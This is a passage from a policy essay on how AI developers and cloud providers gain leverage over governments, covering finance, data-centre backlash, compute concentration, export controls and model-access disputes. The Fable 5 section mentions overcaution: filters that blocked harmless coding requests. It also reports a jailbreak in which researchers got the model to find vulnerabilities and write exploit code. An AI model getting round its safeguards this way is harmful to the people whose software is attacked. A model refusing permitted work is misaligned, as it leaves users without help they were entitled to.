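Sacks's argument is a good reason to let a single developer fail, but a weaker one if several ran out of money at once, which could happen if investors lost faith in AI generally. It is also easy to promise no bailouts when no developer needs one. The Federal Reserve surveyed 23 market contacts in September and October 2026, and 87% named AI as a risk to financial stability, according to Money Talks News' *AI Just Topped the Fed's List of Financial Risks* (2026). Still, the reaction to Friar suggests that politicians saw little to gain from being associated with a bailout.

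### Companies that need other people's money

AI companies have to find more money, whereas Lindblom's investors could simply keep theirs. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon, which is the cash left from their business after paying for capital projects, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a *Financial Times* report. Among the four largest spenders, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

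A company in this position can't easily give up a large market to make a point. Its shareholders already want to know how the spending will pay off, and leaving Europe would make that harder to explain. Developers without another profitable business are more exposed to this pressure, and safety problems can affect their fundraising directly. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year "given everything happening with safety" (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*). Wimbish and Dayen suspect that the companies talk of slowing down more because of their finances than because of safety. Even if they are right, a developer that is short of money needs investors to believe that governments will let it operate.

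But needing money can also lead a developer to tie itself to the state. The AI Now Institute, a research group highly critical of large technology companies, argues that these companies protect themselves against the risks of AI by linking their future to national industrial strategy and government investment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the government and the public "need to have a stake" in AI. Wimbish and Dayen take this as a request for taxpayers' money.

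Public ownership could make a government more hesitant about safety rules. If it held $20 billion of a developer's shares and a rule cut their value by 5%, the government would lose $1 billion, in addition to any lost jobs or tax revenue. The shares would also give the government votes and access to information, which might help its regulators. The stake's effect on safety would depend on whether the officials who managed the shares also had a say over the rules.

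### States that turned data centres away

Investment gives a company leverage only if governments want what it is offering. In 2026, many American states and counties decided they didn't, or at least not on the terms available. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the country's first statewide moratorium on permits for new large data centres, to last up to a year while regulators write stronger standards, according to the Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*.

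Texas, which is much friendlier to business, paused grid approvals for data centres in August. In September its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for them until the grid operator had finished an audit. He said data centres must pay for their own electrical infrastructure and must not use water that local communities need. He also began working with legislators to end the state's incentives for them. The same month, the US House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 to make data centres pay for any extra utility costs they create, according to The Western Journal's *AI Companies and Major Unions Join Together for New Data Center Push*.

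The Atlantic Council piece warns that blocked investment will go abroad, but its example is a hypothetical American town that loses a cluster of chip factories to Malaysia after a fight over a moratorium. Abbott presumably knew that companies could build in another state, and he stopped the permits anyway. The pause was also conditional, so he may have expected most of the companies to wait.

In response, OpenAI, Blackstone, SoftBank, the data-centre operator QTS and several unions launched a coalition in September to work with officials in seven states, including Texas (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). The coalition, the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026), describes itself as the first nationwide partnership of its kind between labour and business. It has run advertisements in Texas urging Abbott to support more data centres. Critics complain that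 data centres bring few permanent jobs (Cawley, 2026, *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*), which may be why the construction unions' support is so useful to the coalition.

The alliance is also offering concessions, proposing that large users pay their own electricity costs and that developers make enforceable commitments on water and community benefits. If companies could rely on officials' fear of losing them, they would have little need to offer these concessions or pay for advertising. If several states adopted the same standards, companies could plan more easily but would have less to gain from making states compete for their investment.

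AI developers face strong opposition to data centres in Indiana, where many residents would welcome a developer's threat to build elsewhere. At least 24 of the state's counties have passed moratoriums and three have banned data centres outright, according to IPM's *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails for Indiana data centers* (2026). In a poll that the coalition paid for, nearly three-quarters of residents opposed new data centres and 19% supported them. Support rose to 44% when the pollsters described the coalition's proposed safeguards.

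Some towns still want the money. In Kokomo, Indiana, Digital Realty, a member of the alliance, has proposed a campus that the mayor expects to bring in $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax once it is finished in 2033. The mayor has refused to offer tax abatements and insists on local union labour. So even a willing host set terms before construction began, when Vernon would have expected it to be weakest.

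None of these restrictions is a safety rule for AI models. The backlash weakens developers' threat not to build, but it doesn't create the same pressure to require safety testing, which doesn't affect anyone's electricity bill. A governor who has just annoyed the industry over electricity might even be more lenient on safety, to show that the state still welcomes investment.

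## Control of computing infrastructure

Governments run much of their own work on computers that belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A cloud provider could therefore hurt a government even if it never planned to build another data centre in the country. Infrastructure dependence is a government's reliance on private systems to carry out its own functions. In theory, it gives a company influence over safety rules in three steps:

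1. A government moves its records and software onto the company's servers.
2. It scraps its own machines and loses the staff who ran them, until it can't do without the supplier.
3. Officials then hesitate to adopt a rule that would impose costs on the supplier.

The third step doesn't follow automatically from the second, because officials also have to expect a loss. A cloud provider that cut off a tax authority in protest at a safety-testing requirement would alarm every other government it serves, so a price rise is a more credible threat.

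Suppose an agency pays $100 million a year for cloud services, and moving to another supplier would cost $150 million. Over a five-year contract, the supplier can charge up to $30 million a year more than its rivals before the agency would save money by leaving. The supplier has no reason to wait for a safety rule before charging that extra amount. If it did wait, it could pass on the whole cost of a rule that cost it $20 million a year, and the agency's managers might oppose the rule for that reason. High switching costs therefore explain expensive contracts better than they explain weak safety rules.

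### The evidence from Washington

Späth and Molinero Junior (2025) claim in *Infrastructural Capture* that all three steps have happened in the United States. They describe a loop in which agencies outsource work to companies and become dependent on them, and the companies then use this leverage to win more outsourcing.

Späth and Molinero Junior give strong evidence for the first step. In 2013 the CIA signed a $600 million contract for Amazon to provide cloud services to all the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon can spend up to $9 billion by 2028 under a contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They also cite a projection that federal cloud spending will grow from about $17 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to at least $30 billion in 2028.

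There is also decent evidence for the second step. Congress's auditors found that restrictive software licences led to higher costs and fewer choices for six agencies, including demands that they buy licences again for use in the cloud. Providers have also offered the government discounts of up to 75%, which attract agencies that will later find it expensive to leave. But agencies can still reduce their dependence on a single provider. The CIA began with only Amazon and signed contracts with five providers in 2020, so it probably depends less on Amazon than it used to.

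The third step is mostly inference. Späth and Molinero Junior write that cloud providers "can and do" use their leverage in Washington, but they don't give a case in which an official weakened a rule for fear of losing cloud services. They discuss a 2025 law on digital currencies at length and attribute it to political appointments, campaign donations and public advocacy, which are forms of instrumental power.

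A clear example of a company's leverage over government comes from space travel. In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts after Musk attacked his budget bill. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but he withdrew the threat the same day, and the bill became law a month later. A government that notices its dependence on a company can also try to reduce it instead of giving way. The Pentagon, for example, has commissioned a satellite network from SpaceX that the military will own and control.

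The US government has also sued its cloud suppliers, bringing competition cases against both Google and Amazon while its agencies were buying cloud services from them. The officials who brought those cases would not have had to move the Pentagon's data themselves, and neither, probably, would officials writing a safety rule. A president, who is responsible for both the regulators and the Pentagon, might be more cautious.

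### Who has the computing power

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google, the largest owner, holds around a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia's chips.

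The overall cloud services market is about as concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives their shares for the last quarter of 2025 as 28%, 21% and 14%, a total of 63%. The two figures may cover slightly different markets, so they don't show that the three companies gained four points in six months.

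The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build frontier models with them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Main owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud providers |
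| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

On these estimates, the two developers that rent, OpenAI and Anthropic, accounted for almost half of the five developers' capacity.

Public research machines have far less computing capacity than OpenAI. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. That is about 0.3% of OpenAI's estimated capacity. Jupiter, a German machine partly funded by the European Union, has about 24,000 similar chips, or about 1.4%.

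### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Cloud providers rent computers to AI developers. They also invest in software companies whose products make their cloud services more attractive, partly to stop those companies from working more closely with a rival cloud provider, as *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* (Tan and Thelen, 2025) explains. For example, Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. The two companies designed supercomputers together, and Microsoft could then offer OpenAI's models to its business customers.

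When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents from earlier that year, and Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Later funding rounds will have changed these shares.

A safety rule for an AI developer can also cost its cloud provider money if the provider owns part of the developer and rents computing capacity to it. For example, if a provider owns 20% of a developer and a rule reduces the developer's profit by $100 million, the provider's share of that loss is $20 million. If the rule also delays a model, and the developer rents $200 million less computing capacity as a result, a provider with a 30% profit margin loses another $60 million in profit. The total loss of $80 million gives the provider a reason to oppose the rule, even if the rule doesn't mention cloud providers. Officials who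 aren't worried about upsetting the developer may still worry about upsetting the provider, which is a much larger company and may also store their department's files.

But the provider can often rent the idle capacity to someone else. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to frontier developers, although their share is growing. If a rival developer takes over the customers and the chips, the provider recovers its $60 million. Google, which builds its own models, might gain from a rule that slowed Anthropic down.

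### Whose leverage is it?

A developer that rents its computers can't threaten to switch off a government's servers. Any influence from running those servers belongs to the cloud provider, and the developer benefits only if the provider takes its side.

The provider does have reasons to take its side. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so its suppliers badly want it to keep growing. Tan and Thelen describe the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI as mutual dependence, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's data centres and Microsoft's own models weren't as good. OpenAI's position seems to have weakened in at least one respect. It used to receive 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold access to its models, and since a renegotiation in April 2026 it has received none, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. (The same deal may have given OpenAI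 other things in return.)

The division between owners and renters is becoming less clear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's chips in 2026, and Synergy Research Group lists OpenAI among the fastest-growing smaller cloud providers. SpaceX rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI business.

The United States government holds some of the leverage over European governments. Tan and Thelen note that European policymakers have begun to worry that a hostile American administration could cut off cloud services and shut down parts of their economies. That threat is more believable than one from Microsoft, because a president wouldn't lose the revenue from those services. If the European Commission softened a safety rule out of this fear, the companies would benefit from a power they don't control.

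Finished data centres can't move, so governments also have leverage over the companies that own them. Tan and Thelen contrast cloud providers with earlier internet companies, which had few physical assets and could move to whichever country had the most convenient laws. They suggest this change is one reason American technology executives became so friendly to Trump, though fear of reprisals and anger at the previous administration would also explain it.

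They call the result a "techno-nationalist alliance", in which the government helps companies build data centres at home and tries to hold back foreign competitors. The Trump administration dropped requirements that its predecessor had attached to this help, including compliance with security measures. The change favoured the companies, but the administration wanted rapid construction anyway, so it isn't good evidence that the government yielded to pressure from them.

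### A handle for regulators

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, argue, conversely, that compute gives governments power over developers. They call compute quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, excludable because sellers can withhold them, and the product of a concentrated supply chain because only a few companies make them. It is also detectable, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

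These properties could let a government learn who is training large models, direct computing power towards safer uses, and enforce its rules by denying chips to a company that breaks them. Sastry and colleagues discuss ideas including an international register of AI chips, limits on how many chips can work together, and a requirement that several parties consent to a risky training run. They disagree with one another about which of these ideas are desirable.

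A large training run is hard to hide because it requires so many chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the format that developers commonly use for training, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that speed, 30,000 chips would take about 96 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Utah bill.

However, OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 could in principle complete the same run in under two days. A regulator therefore can't tell from a large developer's chip count whether it has trained a model above the threshold. The regulator needs records of how the company used its chips.

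Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, and that some narrow models could be dangerous even with little compute. They also warn that control over compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

### Keeping chips from China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions test whether a government can use the supply chain to impose costs on a powerful company, though they aren't safety rules for models. Jensen Huang, as Nvidia's chief executive, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. The government eventually approved some sales but kept its export ban on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

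The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reported that Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia then stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had permission, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Its new chair said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia appears to have acted in anticipation of what officials might do, although it could have had commercial reasons too.

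The restrictions have worked less well on Chinese developers. Even if a seller refuses to ship a chip to China, a Chinese company can rent the same chip in Malaysia over the internet. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. A former OpenAI researcher claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips.

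The US government issued a rule in November that requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain licences for advanced chips. The rule also restricts overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies in China.

Export controls are politically easy because they deny computing power to a foreign rival, and American officials don't mind if a Chinese developer falls behind. If officials denied chips to OpenAI for breaking a safety rule, they would hurt an American company, its suppliers and its roughly one billion users. The controls show that a government can use the supply chain to slow down a developer, but not that it would do this to a domestic one.

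### Cloud providers as record keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that cloud providers help enforce AI rules, much as banks help detect money laundering. Providers would secure their data centres, check the identities of large customers and keep records of them, and in some cases refuse to serve a developer that breaks the law.

Providers already have much of the information, because they need to know how many chips a customer used, and for how long, to bill them. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably also tell whether a customer was training a model or just running one. But without access to the customer's code and data, a provider currently can't check what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety evaluation. So a regulator could learn from Amazon that a developer had trained a very large model, but not whether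 it had skipped safety tests.

In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to domestic customers training frontier models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it covered many other subjects, so the revocation doesn't show that cloud providers had leverage over him.

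The structure of the industry weakens the proposal in two ways. Providers would be reporting on companies they partly own, and Google would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues say that the rules must cover companies that supply their own computing power. A developer could also split its work between two providers, so that each handled only 6 × 10^25 operations and neither saw a run above the threshold. The regulator would have to combine the providers' records to detect this.

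Such a system might also increase the dependence it was meant to overcome. A safety agency that relied on Amazon to find violations would have a new reason to stay on good terms with Amazon. Legal duties with serious penalties would help, since the agency wouldn't be relying on Amazon's goodwill.

### Ways to depend less

Public computing capacity would give a government somewhere to run work that must not be interrupted. The government wouldn't need as much capacity as OpenAI for this or for testing models. At a hypothetical price of $3 per chip per hour, renting 1,000 H100s for a month would cost about $2.2 million, roughly a fifth of the annual budget of the US testing centre. A regulator could use a public machine to test open-weight models without a cloud provider, but not closed ones, because it wouldn't have their weights. Public machines also tend to contain Nvidia chips, so they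 don't reduce dependence on Nvidia.

Using several cloud providers makes it easier to resist a threat from one of them. Späth and Molinero Junior object that this only spreads the dependence across several private companies. They are right that it wouldn't help if all the providers opposed a rule equally, but the providers compete for government contracts, and one that withdrew would lose business to the others. A more practical problem is that an agency can use two providers without being able to replace either. If its payroll runs only on Amazon and its email only on Microsoft, it still can't pay its staff if it loses Amazon.

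In a third approach, financial regulators supervise the suppliers directly. In November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). They first collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Britain designated the same three companies and Oracle in July 2026. Its regulators can now demand information from them, assess how well they would cope with a disruption, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

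In these cases, dependence led to more regulation, the opposite of what the theory of infrastructure dependence predicts. Britain designated the four companies because so many banks rely on them. This isn't a hard test of the theory, though, because the companies publicly accepted the regime and the regime is narrow. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that oversight covers only the resilience of the services the companies provide to financial firms. The regime gives regulators no authority over how Google tests its models, and it doesn't cover the government's own use of the cloud.

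A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as critical third parties alongside cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026), but the first four designations were all for cloud and related technology services. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that AI models also need a different kind of supervision. Existing resilience rules focus mostly on outages, but a model can keep responding on time while its answers get worse, perhaps because the developer has changed it. He wants financial firms to record which important services depend on which model, decide in advance how much error they will tolerate, and have a fallback ready. If government departments did the same, officials would better understand what they would lose if a supplier left.

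## Granting and withholding access to AI models

A developer that rents all its computers still decides who may use its models. It can delay a launch in one country, offer a version only to chosen customers or end a ministry's access. These decisions could affect safety rules because officials want the model for their own work or fear angering voters who would lose access to it.

### Users as allies

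*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) defines platform power as the influence a company gains because its users would resent losing its service. Like business power in Lindblom's account, it works mostly through politicians' fear of the consequences, without any request from the company. But here politicians fear annoyed voters rather than lost jobs. Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and nobody expects a new law to stop them from investing in their own services.

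Platform power requires users who both depend on a company and like it. People depend on their electricity supplier but don't love it, so they are happy for politicians to control its prices. They love Lego but can live without it. Amazon had customers who both depended on it and liked it, which made politicians reluctant to interfere.

Users can also turn against a company. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting data through big internet companies, Europeans became more suspicious of those companies, and the EU strengthened its draft privacy law. In Denmark, unions attacked Uber by asking who would pay for the welfare state if Uber drivers avoided tax. Danes responded to this argument as taxpayers, while many Americans had thought of Uber mainly as a cheap ride.

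Platform power also depends on where users vote. Uber's passengers mostly live in the city that regulates it, but Airbnb's guests live elsewhere, which may be why mayors have been tougher on Airbnb. Independent regulators should also be harder to sway than politicians. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free but limited internet service and urged users to write to the telecoms regulator, which complained of an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the company. Culpepper and Thelen use these cases as illustrations, because platform power was too new for them to test their idea systematically.

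### How loyal are AI users?

ChatGPT users seem less tied to ChatGPT than Facebook users are to Facebook. Someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with friends who stay, but a student who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini will often get a similar answer to the same question. Businesses find switching harder because they have to retest their software with the new model. Saved conversations also discourage people from leaving.

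There is some evidence that users become attached to particular models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. But users also switch. In late February 2026, Anthropic's Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store while the company was publicly fighting the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons. Many of the new users were presumably acting as citizens, in Culpepper and Thelen's sense, and they only had to download an app to do so.

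Users who can switch easily have little reason to help a company fight a rule that affects only that company. They have more to lose from a rule that delays every frontier model. But most safety rules impose requirements that users would hardly notice, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident. Platform power should therefore protect developers mainly against rules that would delay or remove a popular model.

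### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, hadn't told people about the collection and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its global turnover if it failed to respond. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy the day after the order.

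Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate, as platform power would lead a politician to do. But the authority was independent of him and kept the order in place. In April it published a list of conditions, and OpenAI met enough of them for ChatGPT to return on the 28th. The company explained more fully how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The authority also compromised by letting the service resume before deciding whether the training had been legal.

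OpenAI's withdrawal from Italy looks like legal caution. The company was facing a fine, didn't claim that ChatGPT was unsafe for Italians, and came back without any change in the law. Many Italians also got around the block, which gave them less reason to complain to the government about it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for evading internet blocks rose.

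### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have also kept AI products out of the European Union without being ordered to:

| Product | Withheld from | Main reason given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | June 2023 | The Irish data regulator was still waiting for Google's privacy assessment | Launched in July 2023 |
| Meta's AI assistant | June 2024 | The Irish regulator had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts | Text-only version launched in March 2025 |
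| Meta's Llama models that handle images | July 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation | Licences still excluded EU developers in April 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence | June 2024 | A competition law that makes Apple open its products to rivals | Reached iPhones in spring 2025 |

A company that withholds a model out of caution can be expected to launch it after solving its particular legal problem, while one that is bargaining can be expected to hold out for a change in the law and tell voters whom to blame.

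Google's delay in releasing Bard is consistent with caution, since Bard arrived a month later with new privacy controls. Meta's delay in releasing its assistant is also consistent with caution, since Meta launched it without having trained it on Europeans' posts.

The Llama case is less clear. Meta planned to release the same models in Britain, whose data law is almost identical to the EU's, and said British regulators had been clearer about what the law allowed. In September 2024, Meta and other companies published an open letter warning that Europe would miss out on such models unless regulators provided more certainty. The letter was bargaining, but Meta may also have been cautious because it didn't yet know whether it could train on Europeans' data.

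Apple, which isn't a frontier developer, delayed launching Apple Intelligence in the EU, saying that a law requiring it to open its products to rivals could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the delay as an admission that Apple wanted to disable competition. The delay didn't soften the law. In March 2025, the Commission ordered Apple to open more iPhone features to other companies' devices, and Apple Intelligence launched in the EU less than two weeks later.

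These disputes concerned privacy and competition law, so they are only indirect evidence about safety rules. Privacy law can forbid the use of a model's training data, which gives a company a good reason to keep the model out of a market, but a duty to publish a safety framework gives it no such reason.

### Models for chosen customers

In 2026, Anthropic began to withhold its strongest model from almost everyone. It first introduced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to a select group of users (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block hacking requests (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's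 defensive cybersecurity programme.

Safety is a credible motive for these restrictions. A bank's security team and a thief might both ask the model to find flaws in the same program, so the developer can't always tell them apart by their requests and has to choose its customers instead. Anthropic also gave up sales by restricting Mythos, and it annoyed Fable's users by blocking some harmless requests. Legal caution would lead to the same policy, because a company could expect lawsuits if its model helped someone shut down a power grid.

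Developers could also use restricted access in bargaining. An official whose country is waiting for a model that finds flaws in its hospitals' software might hesitate to propose a rule the developer dislikes. Showing that this has happened would require a case in which a developer offered or refused access in connection with a rule, and no such case has become public.

Even a developer's chosen partners aren't dependable allies. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and an investor in Anthropic, but a report by Amazon researchers led the US government to act against Fable.

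### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, whether they were in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

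The letter relied on export control law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

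The legal basis was doubtful for at least two reasons. One of the regulations cited in the letter covers military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to all foreigners. Export law also treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export only if the company releases the technology itself, such as source code. Fable's users send questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights. The regulations don't count merely potential access to technology as a release, which would weaken a reply from the department that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting millions of its answers.

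The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the order was proportionate.

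On 26 June, the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to access Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

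Anthropic made technical concessions too. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. Some of this built on existing cooperation, and Anthropic had already said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. But it made these commitments while its best product was off the market or had only just been cleared to return.

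The order was a difficult test of Culpepper and Thelen's theory. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and officials cut them all off. The order targeted foreigners, who can't vote in American elections. Americans also lost access, but they could use Anthropic's older models or another company's. The government might have hesitated more if Fable had been the only good model available. The prospect of angry users may still have encouraged it to settle quickly.

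Legal doubts about the controls helped Anthropic very little. Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later. A developer that is losing customers every day can't wait for a court to rule, so even an order that a judge might overturn gives the government leverage. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry that the government could switch off the company's models at any time.

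By the end of June, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although Altman said the process wasn't optimal. Anthropic had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so OpenAI had a recent example of what could follow a refusal. OpenAI may have agreed with the government about the risk. If it also wanted to avoid the same outcome, then a developer was adjusting to how the government might react, rather than the government adjusting to how a developer might react.

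### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

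In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department that its AI contracts must permit "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a public statement that day, Amodei said that officials had threatened both to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to compel its cooperation. He called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

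President Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its offices to stop using Claude within 180 days. It also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The government relied on two laws, which Anthropic challenged in different courts:

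| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement statute for the military, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

The Californian judge, Rita Lin, had already sided with Anthropic in March, at an early stage of the case. Her final ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". She found that enforcing a contract in good faith didn't make Anthropic an adversary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she also found the government had unconstitutionally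 punished the company for its public statements.

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April, it refused to suspend the ban, describing what was at stake for Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September, two of its three judges held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, within the meaning of the 2018 law, by training it to refuse certain tasks. They accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but said the law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's views on safety.

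Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulation" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside sabotage and malicious tampering. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. National Law Review adds that a software company might qualify for blacklisting simply because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

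On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court still hadn't decided two days later, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings before. The ban remains in force in the meantime, though the September ruling doesn't exclude Claude from the rest of the government.

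Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, reasonably defends the Pentagon's position by arguing that the military faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses of it. A commander may not want to find out during an operation that a model will refuse a task. But this is mainly a reason to buy a different model, and a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for tasks that its restrictions don't affect. The court did accept, however, that reviewing each use separately would have been slow and expensive.

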